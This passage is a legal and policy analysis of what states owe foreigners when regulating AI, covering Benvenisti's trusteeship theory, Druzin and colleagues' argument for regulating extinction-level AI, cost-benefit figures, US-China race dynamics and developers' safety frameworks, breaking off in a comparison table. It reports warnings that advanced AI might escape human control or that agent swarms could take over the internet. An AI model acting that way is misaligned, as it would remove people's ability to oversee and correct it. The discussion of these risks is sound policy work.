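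He stops well short of asking states to give foreigners' interests the same weight as their citizens'. He thinks a state may have good reasons to put its citizens first, and he keeps its duties to foreigners small because he worries about imposing global burdens on states before anyone has agreed how to share them. An example from Christian Wolff, an eighteenth-century philosopher he cites, shows how much discretion he leaves to the state. A nation with plenty of grain ought to sell some to a nation that is short of it, unless it fears running short itself. But the nation with the grain decides whether it can safely sell, and the other must accept its decision.

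Replying to critics in *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti (2013) used Australia's case against Japanese whaling to illustrate a state's duty to account for its decisions. If Australia was right, Japan would have to supply better evidence that it was killing whales for science and seriously consider other countries' views, but the final decision would stay with Japan. No court enforces this duty, which relies on public shaming. The International Court of Justice went further in 2014, when it examined Japan's reasons, found them inadequate and ordered Japan to revoke the whaling permits. It could do so because a whaling treaty set the standard and both countries had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. An affected state with a complaint about an American AI model has neither a treaty that sets a standard nor a court whose jurisdiction both countries have accepted.

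In one respect, Benvenisti asks for more than his word "minimal" suggests. He told his critics that a state must also account for failing to improve foreigners' lives. His example was India's Supreme Court, which had denied the drug company Novartis extended patent protection and endorsed parliament's wish to keep medicines accessible to poor people outside India. On this view, a host state must account for letting a developer withhold a useful medical model from Africa, as well as for allowing the release of a dangerous model.

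### How much more fellow citizens may count

This position lies between two camps in moral philosophy. One is cosmopolitanism, whose proponents, such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, hold that every person matters equally and that a border does not by itself reduce what we owe someone. A strict cosmopolitan would want an American regulator to give a death in Lagos the same weight as a death in Los Angeles. Benvenisti wants the regulator to consider the death in Lagos and to explain any decision to put other things first.

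The other camp holds that fellow citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that the demands of equality arise only among people who live under the same institutions, which make laws in their name and force them to obey. On his view, Americans can demand a justification for the inequalities that American law produces among them, but Kenyans cannot. David Miller gives more weight to nationality, because a nation's members share a way of life and a sense of responsibility for one another. He thinks we owe foreigners respect for their basic rights but not equality with our compatriots.

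Nagel and Miller both think there are limits on what a country may do to outsiders. Nagel accepts a basic humanitarian morality that applies to everyone. It forbids violence and enslavement, and it requires us to relieve others from extreme threats if we can do so without serious sacrifice. Miller thinks our duty not to violate basic rights ourselves is as strong toward foreigners as toward compatriots. He allows more priority for compatriots when we are protecting people from violations by others.

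Under Miller's distinction, an American agency that uses a model to attack a foreign power grid may not count the victims for less than Americans. If a private developer releases the model and a criminal misuses it, the American government has only failed to protect people from someone else, and its defenders can argue that Americans come first. Nagel's humanitarian duty narrows the gap between these cases when the threat is extreme and can be prevented with little sacrifice. That would include an engineered pandemic but not a chatbot that gives mediocre legal advice in Swahili.

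The two camps therefore agree on more than their dispute suggests, at least about severe harm. They disagree more sharply about whether states must give foreigners a voice. Nagel could say that only the people whom a law coerces are entitled to help make it, so a Kenyan has a claim not to be harmed by an American model but no claim to take part in decisions about it. Benvenisti's best reply is that officials who never hear from Kenyans will probably misjudge how they might be harmed, so even someone who accepts only the duty not to harm has a reason to listen.

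### Objections to the foundations

McCrudden, in *AJIL Symposium*, agreed that states have moral duties beyond their borders but doubted that Benvenisti had shown where those duties come from. His example was Britain's dispute with the European Court of Human Rights over votes for prisoners. British defiance might encourage governments with much worse records, and he asked why Britain should care. He found reasons that required nothing as ambitious as a trust for humanity, namely Britain's own interest in a stable Europe, the promise it made when it joined the human rights convention, and perhaps common membership of a European community.

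Benvenisti answered that such reasons would not move a state that could expect nothing in return. The example of AI supports his argument. Self-interest gives the United States a reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, which would kill Americans too, but hardly any reason to care whether a chatbot is safe in Burmese. No host state has made people abroad a general promise about AI like the one Britain made under the convention.

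McCrudden also objected that Benvenisti gave no evidence for the idea that humanity once handed out territory to states. In *AJIL Symposium*, von Bogdandy and Schmalz (2013) similarly complained that Benvenisti wrote as though humanity were a person with a will, when they could see only particular institutions. Benvenisti replied that he used "humanity" as shorthand for all humans, whose dignity came before any state. This reply seems adequate, since the argument from equal worth does not require that anyone handed out territory.

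McCrudden's complaint about scope is harder to dismiss. A duty to consider every foreigner whom any policy affects would involve every part of government, and Benvenisti admitted that he was even less of a minimalist than McCrudden had realised. Haiti would also owe the United States as much consideration as the United States owed Haiti. Von Bogdandy and Schmalz made a similar point by extending the high-rise comparison, noting that some owners have special voting rights and a mansion out of town. For AI, this inequality supports the theory, because the duties would fall mainly on the two governments that host most developers, and both can afford the officials needed to carry them out.

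### The history of the word

*Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (Fitzmaurice 2015) traces three ideas that Benvenisti relies on and that European empires used to take land: human fellowship, the efficient use of the earth and care for others' interests. In 1612 William Strachey, secretary of the English colony in Virginia, argued that the common fellowship of mankind gave the English a right to land and trade there, and that they could answer resistance with force. Ten years later the poet John Donne preached to the Virginia Company that land had to serve the good of mankind in general, so newcomers could take what its inhabitants left unused. The delegates at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 professed concern for the well-being of Africans, but they also helped King Leopold II of Belgium win recognition for his Congo Free State, where several million people died.

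Other contributors to the same 2015 journal issue raised similar worries. David Dyzenhaus discussed the German jurist Carl Schmitt's claim that anyone who invokes humanity already has a firm idea of what humanity requires. The claim fits some AI companies fairly well, because a developer that says it builds AI for the benefit of humanity has usually decided for itself what that benefit is.

Fitzmaurice did not think the history discredited the concept for good. He saw political ideas as tools that people can put to new uses, and thought only the context of a claim shows whether someone is accepting a limit or excusing expansion. Benvenisti's main answer is that his version limits states, because it gives a powerful state no right to enter anyone else's territory and instead brings foreigners into that state's own deliberations. This answer works for the duties to listen and explain, but less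 well for the duty to help, because a host state that withholds a model from a country "for its own good", or pushes the country to accept one, is again deciding what foreigners need. The only safeguard he offers against this is that the state must hear them first.

The word "trustee" also comes from private law, where its meaning is stricter. Someone who holds a house in trust for a child must manage it solely for the child's benefit, and the child can take him to court. A state that favors its own citizens and that foreigners cannot sue fits this meaning poorly. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, replied that he meant trust in a general sense, and that the word had entered public law long ago. English judges used it from the early seventeenth century to limit officeholders, and Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 described magistrates as the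 people's trustees.

Benvenisti also denied that calling a state a trustee means that anyone should trust it. People need trustees when they cannot check on those who hold power over them, so the trustee is suspect from the start and has to prove that it serves their interests. He preferred "trusteeship" to gentler words like "stewardship" because its history is a warning about abuse. This is a good defence of the word, but it makes enforcement more important. If trustees are suspect, letting them judge their own conduct is not much of an improvement, and Benvenisti accepted that someone still had to work out how to monitor them.

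### The phrase in the climate opinion

The International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase in its climate opinion, writing that "present generations are trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

The Court used the idea of trusteeship differently from Benvenisti. His trustees are states, and he is mostly concerned with foreigners who are alive now, although he counts past and future generations among those for whom states hold their powers. The Court's trustees are everyone alive today, and their beneficiaries are people not yet born. In the Court's view, fairness between generations guides the interpretation of states' existing duties but cannot create new duties or stretch existing ones past their limits. States must give due regard to future generations when they carry out those duties, which resembles Benvenisti's duty to consider foreigners'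 interests. A commentator on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, called the Court's passage "rather jaw-dropping" but agreed that it creates no separate obligation.

Benvenisti claims partial support for his theory from the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change. According to the abstract in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026), he argues that the judges rejected a purely domestic idea of a state's responsibility and required states to take others into account, while developing trusteeship in ways he had not foreseen. He adds that his theory can settle when states' duties over greenhouse gases arise, which he thinks the opinion leaves open. Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, similarly see the opinion as part of a wider shift in international law toward interests that all states share.

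So far the passage is of little use on questions about AI. It could help a court interpret an existing duty broadly, for instance by counting future people among those an AI catastrophe would harm. But it is only a guide to interpretation, so it cannot settle whether the no-harm rule covers software.

### Before a host state approves a model

Suppose American law required developers to get a licence before releasing a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software, and the licensing agency accepted the duties Benvenisti proposes.

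The agency would first work out whom abroad the release would affect and how badly. Foreign hospitals, banks and water companies run much of the same software as American ones. Some governments might use the model to break into dissidents' phones. The agency would also count the benefits, such as repairs that foreign engineers could make to their systems with the model. Unlike the duty to notify in the 2001 articles, Benvenisti's duty does not depend on a risk of significant harm.

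It would then put its findings in writing. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) suggests an "international impact statement", modeled on the environmental statements that American agencies have long prepared. An environmental statement requires officials to examine the effects of a decision before making it, but does not dictate the outcome.

Next the agency would invite comments from governments, hospitals, security researchers and civil society groups abroad. To avoid helping attackers, the public notice would describe only the likely effects, and the agency would share technical details in confidence with foreign agencies that defend computer networks. The comment period would have to be short, perhaps a month, or the model would be out of date before the agency finished reviewing the comments.

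Benvenisti's duty of accommodation is limited, because it applies only where accommodation costs the state nothing. Suppose foreign hospitals ask the agency to warn them about the flaws the model has found, and to delay the release by two months while they repair their systems. The warning costs the United States almost nothing, unless its intelligence services want to exploit the flaws. The delay costs the developer money, and an American official would surely say that a loss to a leading American company racing Chinese rivals is a cost to the country. On that reading, the agency must give the warning but need not order the delay.

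His exception for catastrophes might change this, but it leaves open whether a state must bear costs to avert a catastrophe or only to help after one. Someone who took the theory seriously would choose the first reading, since a duty that begins after the grid has failed does little good. The agency would then have to decide how probable a disaster must be before the exception applies.

Finally, the agency would decide and publish its reasons, including its reasons for turning down foreign requests. It could lawfully put American interests first, so the result might be the same as without these steps. But the written record could be used in a later claim under the no-harm rule as evidence that the agency foresaw the harm, a use Benvenisti does not emphasise. Officials would see this too, which is one reason to expect them to resist.

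Opinio Juris describes other difficulties. American agencies dislike new paperwork, and the departments whose decisions affect foreigners most, including Defense and Homeland Security, have traditionally escaped such requirements. Members of Congress see themselves as representing only Americans. A host state with no licensing system would face a simpler difficulty, because it would have no decision to attach these steps to. Benvenisti would presumably want that state to explain why it has no such system.

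### Who should speak for people abroad

Many governments would object that this procedure bypasses them. Kenyans elect their own government, and an American agency that consults Kenyan activists is choosing which Kenyans to believe and might prefer those who agree with it. Pulp Mills fits this objection because the duties in that case were between governments. So does von Bogdandy and Schmalz's point that humanity cannot state its own preferences, which makes the institutions that state them very important.

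The objection is not decisive, because Benvenisti wants host states to listen to foreigners rather than speak for them, and they can listen to foreign governments first. But some people have governments that will not speak for them. A government that plans to use a model against its dissidents will not warn Washington of the danger to them. Other governments lack the staff to assess a model, or depend too much on American trade to complain. Benvenisti's work with the political scientist George Downs suggests a further problem, that developing countries have more varied interests than rich ones and are easier for powerful states to divide.

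Opinio Juris answers that foreigners already get a hearing in Washington through lobbyists for foreign companies, their own governments and organisations like Human Rights Watch. This is true for some foreigners, since a foreign bank can hire a lobbyist and a persecuted journalist may find a human rights group. Patients who receive bad advice in a language that few engineers speak are less likely to have either.

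There is a precedent for hearing people as well as governments. The Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, has a committee that reviews compliance. In 2005 the committee faulted Ukraine over a shipping canal in the Danube delta, near Romania, and treated foreign environmental groups that had shown an interest as part of the public concerned. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the convention, but the case shows that a state can hear foreign groups without displacing their governments. A host state could sensibly give a foreign government the most weight on questions of national policy, such as whether to accept more risk in exchange for earlier access. It should give that government less weight when the people at risk are the government's own critics.

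### Companies with the power of states

If the duty comes from having power over people who have no say, it is hard to see why only states should owe it. Chesterman's comparison of technology giants with the East India Company suggests that companies should owe it too. Benvenisti himself lists multinational corporations, alongside powerful foreign states, among the bodies that leave individuals with little say and no way out.

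Only some of Benvenisti's grounds for treating states as trustees of humanity apply to AI developers. The argument from self-determination applies because a developer that changes what its chatbot will discuss can alter daily life for hundreds of millions of people who never voted for its directors. The argument from equal moral worth also applies, since it covers anyone who exercises power. The argument from territory does not apply because companies don't govern land, though one could argue that a developer owes something to the people around the world whose writing trained its model. A state can defend favoring its citizens by pointing to the taxes citizens pay and the laws they obey. A developer has no citizens, so it can defend treating users in Ohio better than users in Nairobi only on commercial grounds, such as profit or the cost of equal treatment, and these are weaker than the ties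 on which Miller and Nagel rely.

The minimal duties would also suit a developer fairly well. It could test for effects abroad, take comments from foreign users and publish its reasons without waiting for a legislature. But it is unclear to whom it would answer. The Virginia Company was also a business, and its arguments from common fellowship helped to justify taking land. Edmund Burke told the House of Commons in 1783 that the East India Company held its power over Indians in trust and had to account for it, by which he meant to Parliament, which had granted the company's charter and had no Indian members.

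## The argument that states must regulate AI that could kill everyone

Under Benvenisti's proposal, a host state that has heard people abroad and explained itself may still put its own citizens first. A more demanding argument concerns AI that might kill everyone. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that international law already obliges states to regulate such AI, even though nobody knows how likely the disaster is. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument has five steps:

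1. Advanced AI might escape human control and cause human extinction. The chance is above zero, and nobody could undo the result.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a government that waits while a threat of irreversible harm grows.
3. The right to life obliges each state to protect people from threats it can foresee, including threats that may never materialise.
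4. That obligation extends to people abroad when the danger starts on the state's own territory.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development, including development by private companies.

The conclusion applies only to governments. Druzin and colleagues concede that international human rights law does not currently require private companies to take any precautions against extinction. If the argument is right, a developer could ignore the danger without breaking international law, but its host state would be in breach.

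### How much evidence a state needs

A chance above zero is a very low bar, since a great many experiments that nobody wants to ban also meet it. Courts have set a higher one. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that governments sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete.

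The evidence in the article is mixed. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or higher, a claim that seems too strong. They also cite a separate 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was 5 percent. Others saw no case for regulation, including the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which complained that a Californian safety bill would make developers write "speculative fiction".

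In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun our ability to control the results. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 12 September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

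These warnings are opinions, and the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown that preserves their lead. But the people who build a technology are usually the least likely to exaggerate its dangers, and a court looking for plausible indications of danger would find their warnings hard to dismiss. The first step of the argument still holds if "above zero" is replaced with "plausible, according to many of those who know the systems best".

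### Whether precaution is binding law

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Treaties on the climate, biodiversity and toxic chemicals contain similar language. But a treaty binds only its members, so the principle applies to AI only if it has also become customary law or a general principle of law, which courts derive from what legal systems have in common.

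International courts have not settled whether the precautionary principle is customary law. The deep-sea mining judges saw a "trend" towards making it so, and a leading textbook on environmental law describes a strong case for customary status. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that states must act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, but only where the environment is at stake.

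Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution has already spread to food safety and public health, and that its original purpose was to protect human beings. They also rely on EU courts, which treat it as a general principle of EU law, though EU law doesn't bind the United States or China. These points make a decent case for extending the principle to AI, but they don't show that states have already extended it.

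The precautionary principle may oblige a government to act or merely allow it to. James Crawford, an Australian lawyer who served on the International Court of Justice, wrote that the principle can be read as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. On this reading, the United States could restrict a risky model without breaking its trade commitments, but it could also do nothing. Druzin and colleagues prefer to read the principle as an obligation, and would also require developers to prove their products safe before selling them. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in Pulp Mills.

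The argument would be better off without the claim that precaution is customary law in its own right. Both the 2011 judges and the International Court of Justice, in its climate opinion, connected precaution to due diligence. A state that ignores plausible signs of a grave danger has not exercised due diligence, whether or not precaution is also custom. The argument would then depend more on the no-harm rule, which due diligence belongs to, and governments still disagree about whether that rule covers software.

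### What the right to life demands

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's "inherent right to life". This restricts killing by the state and also requires governments to protect people from others. According to General Comment 36 by the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to climate change and environmental damage, though it did not mention human extinction by AI. Its comments do not bind states, but courts often follow them.

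The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. Druzin and colleagues infer from such cases that a state would have to license and supervise AI, require those in charge to take practical safety measures, and investigate and prosecute after a disaster. The Court lets each government choose its means, so a fairly modest statute might be enough. Neither the Court nor the article specifies how small the remaining risk must be. For now, developers largely decide that for themselves in their safety frameworks.

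The precedents are weaker where the danger is remote. The Court requires a "real and immediate risk" before police must protect a particular person from a killer. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered deaths that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee found no violation of the islanders' right to life, reasoning that Australia still had time to protect them. It found violations only of their rights to family life and culture.

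The Urgenda case in the Netherlands is a better precedent. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level, partly because climate change threatened the lives of Dutch residents. The judges found a duty even though the harm was gradual, worldwide and mostly in the future. But they could rely on decades of scientific reports that governments had approved, and no comparable body of agreed findings exists for extinction by AI.

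### Whether the duty reaches people abroad

Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction. It is hard to say whether someone in Nairobi comes within American jurisdiction because an American company's model endangers her.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 opinion that when pollution crosses a border and violates people's rights, those people are under the jurisdiction of the state where it began, provided there is a causal link. Colombia had asked the Court about damage to the Caribbean Sea. The Court reasoned that the state where the pollution began controls the activity and is in a position to stop it. Druzin and colleagues rely on this opinion and conclude that the same rule "clearly" covers AI.

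The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in *Duarte Agostinho* in April 2024. Six young people in Portugal had brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other countries, and the Court held that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over them. It reasoned that if harmful effects abroad were enough to establish jurisdiction, almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any of these states, and governments could not foresee whom they owed duties to. On the same day, it held that Switzerland had violated the rights of older Swiss women by doing too little about climate change. Under European law, a state can owe its residents climate protection that it does not owe to people abroad.

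AI fits the Inter-American test better than greenhouse gas emissions do. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so no government can prevent the harm to Portugal on its own. A dangerous AI model comes from one developer in one or two places, and a host state could stop its release. The chain of causes would also be shorter. A claimant in Strasbourg could use these differences to distinguish *Duarte Agostinho*, but she would probably lose. The judges in that case objected to an open-ended class of claimants, and a threat of extinction would make everyone a potential claimant.

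The Human Rights Committee's position is closer to that of the Inter-American Court. General Comment 36 requires states to control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. This requirement may be the argument's best support for obligations to people abroad.

The United States rejects the view that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people outside its territory. The covenant covers individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and since 1995 American governments have insisted that a person must meet both conditions. The International Court of Justice and the Human Rights Committee disagree. So did Harold Koh, who as the State Department's legal adviser wrote in 2010 that a state must respect covenant rights wherever it has authority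 or effective control, but the Obama administration kept the old position. Even Koh's reading would not require the United States to regulate AI developers to protect people abroad, because he thought the duty to protect people from third parties, for example by passing laws, stopped at the border. China has never ratified the covenant, so a claim against it would have to rest on the customary right to life.

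Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because tribunals already exist to hear such complaints. But those tribunals have little power over the two main host states of AI developers. The United States has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court enforces, or the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. In 1992 it agreed to let other governments bring complaints to the Committee, but that procedure leads to conciliation, not a binding judgment. The most promising case would probably be a British resident's complaint against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

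The dispute over jurisdiction may matter less when the risk is human extinction. An AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too, and the United States accepts that the covenant protects Americans at home. A law that protected them from extinction would also protect Kenyans. The dispute still matters for disasters that mostly strike other countries, and for how much a government should be willing to spend on prevention.

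### Koh and Walton's answer to the September warnings

Four days after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Koh returned to the subject with a fellow international lawyer, Beatrice Walton. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Koh has helped make rules before where diplomats were stuck. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he and other scholars formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than a hundred leading experts signed each statement, the United Nations has since quoted the group's work, and the group planned to take up AI.

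A similar statement on extinction risk could be useful, for example if it declared that due diligence requires a host state to inspect developers who say their own products are dangerous. Experts can't create customary law by signing a document, and the US government has ignored Koh's legal advice on the covenant before. But other governments' silence has made it easy for host states to treat the question as open, and a draft would at least give those governments something to endorse or reject.

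Developers' published test results had already made it harder for a host state to claim that the threat was unforeseeable, and the warnings make it harder still, even without a new text. In a case about electronic cigarettes, the European Union's highest court held that public authorities must act once they learn of serious scientific information about a possible danger to health. An American court would not apply that rule, but the reasoning is hard to fault. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump responded by resisting calls for a slowdown and lashing out at Anthropic.

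### What changes if a state counts only its citizens

About 340 million of the world's 8.3 billion people live in the United States. A 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction means about 8.3 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). About 340,000 of those would be in the United States and about 8 million, or 96 percent, would be in other countries.

American agencies already put a price on reducing such risks. They value the prevention of one statistical death at roughly $13 million, a figure based on how much people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The most that a government should pay for it depends on whose deaths it counts:

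| People counted | Population | Expected deaths avoided | Maximum worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| British residents | 70 million | 70 | $0.9 billion |
| American residents | 340 million | 340 | $4.4 billion |
| Chinese residents | 1.4 billion | 1,400 | $18 billion |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | 8,300 | $108 billion |

Suppose the measure is three more months of testing before a release, at a cost of $20 billion in lost sales and delayed benefits. An American official who counts only residents would reject it because the cost is more than four times the benefit to them, while one who counts everyone would approve it because the total benefit is more than five times the cost. At any cost between $4.4 billion and $108 billion, the decision depends on whether the official counts foreigners.

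The table applies the American value of a life to everyone. Poorer countries use lower values because their people can pay less to avoid danger. Using those values would reduce the figure in the bottom row a good deal, but only by treating a Kenyan's death as a smaller loss because Kenyans are poor.

The US government has made this kind of calculation before. The first Trump administration cut the official estimate of the damage caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide from around $50 to $7 or less, largely by leaving out harm to other countries. In 2025 the second Trump administration restored the older general guidance, under which agencies should focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents.

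In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley say they think a government has reason to spend enormous sums on preventing catastrophes even if it ignores foreigners and future generations. They apply ordinary American cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures costing at most $400 billion, which they estimate could lower the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. With today's population, that is about $1.2 million per American life saved in expectation, less than a tenth of what US agencies are prepared to pay.

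Their reply makes the calculation matter much less in practice, at least for now. Cheap, effective precautions are worth their cost whether a government counts only its own citizens or everyone, and the United States has taken few of them. A government that doesn't do what its own citizens' safety already justifies is neglectful more than selfish. But the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point is a judgement that nobody can check. The reply also no longer applies once the cheap measures are in place and the next ones cost more than $4.4 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. And it gives a host state no reason to care about a disaster that rich countries could keep out, such as an engineered virus that spreads in Lagos long before a vaccine is available there.

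Expected deaths can also support the case against regulation. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain while the existential risk is disputed. If advanced AI would prevent one in seven of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a figure invented for illustration, a year's delay would lead to about 8.6 million deaths. That is slightly more than the expected deaths from a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. Anyone who counts the risk to foreigners also has to count the benefits to them. Druzin and colleagues respond that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They are right, but Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least burdensome effective measure, which would rarely be a long general halt for a technology with large benefits.

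### If one host state holds back

The most common objection is that restraint by one host state lets another take the lead. If the United States slows its companies, Chinese developers may build the same systems, perhaps with less care, and people abroad will be no safer.

Courts have rejected similar excuses about the climate. In Urgenda, the Dutch government argued that other countries would cancel out its emissions cuts, and the judges replied that every state must do its share. The comparison doesn't fit AI well, though, because each tonne of carbon dioxide the Netherlands avoids emitting reduces warming a little whatever other countries do, while an American pause in AI development could increase the total danger.

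Whether an American pause would reduce the risk of extinction depends on how likely it is that a more dangerous system would come first elsewhere. Suppose an American developer's next system carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, and a Chinese system would carry twice that. If a pause creates a 60 percent chance that the Chinese system comes first, the risk rises to 1.2 in 1,000. If the chance is 30 percent, the risk falls to 0.6 in 1,000. People who agree that states have a duty to regulate can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how likely China is to get there first. The calculation assumes that the American risk is fixed, but a company that fears losing a race may test less and take more chances.

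Druzin and colleagues accept that countries are trapped in an arms race that none can slow alone. They describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They hope shared legal rules can end the race. This is the least developed part of their argument, because they note that the dilemma arises where no third party enforces agreements, and nobody can enforce one against the United States or China.

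Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. This holds only if racing is so dangerous that each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the expected American loss in the table's terms is $4.4 trillion, and a president might think a decisive lead over China is worth more. At 1 in 20, the median estimate in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the expected loss is 17 million American deaths, or about $220 trillion, several times the country's annual output. Fear of a rival is therefore a good reason to race only for those who think the risk is small.

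Even then, each side needs to know that the other is holding back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can impose limits on frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and curbing dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. Their proposal centers on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Nobody has tried such a system for AI. The companies have not solved the problem either. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the labs' agreement in September would be harder to put into practice.

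The objection applies mainly to slowing down AI development. It does not excuse a host state from requiring developers to report dangerous incidents or to protect their models against theft, which helps to preserve the state's lead. It also does not excuse a government that makes the race worse. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) accuses the American plan of provoking nationalistic competition and deliberately undermining regulation at home and abroad. If so, the United States is partly responsible for the pressure it would cite in its defence.

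It also leaves intact the duty to cooperate, which has firmer legal support than a duty to halt. In 2001 Ireland tried to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea let the plant open, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out ways of dealing with them. In July the employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request. It did not call for an immediate pause, but asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if needed. More than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts had already called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI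 safety in open letter* (2025). A host state does not fall behind a rival by talking to it, so refusing to negotiate is the hardest choice for a government to defend.

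## Whose lives count in developers' safety frameworks and AI safety laws

While governments put off the question of what they owe people abroad, developers have been writing their own rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. In these policies, a company explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. The companies agreed to set their risk thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments". They did not promise to seek input from the governments of other countries where people would use the models.

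Legislators then borrowed from the frameworks. GovAI, an AI governance research group, describes them in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company's view of what counts as a disaster can therefore become part of the law.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The documents differ widely in the scale of harm they address. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, covers harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely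 injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to mass casualties and severe harm without giving a number.

China's best-known equivalent is the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It deals with severe threats to public health, national security and social stability.

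*California SB 53* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to a significant impact on the EU market. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that one criterion for this risk is market impact, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The EU's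 voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

The table compares the seven on five points, with the original wording in quotation marks where it settles the matter.

| Document | Deaths and losses that count | Who must hear, and when | Languages and countries tested | People abroad consulted | Room to relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "existential threats" and similar; no figure | No authority; public risk report every 3–6 months | None named | Not required | "cannot commit" alone to its industry-wide standards |
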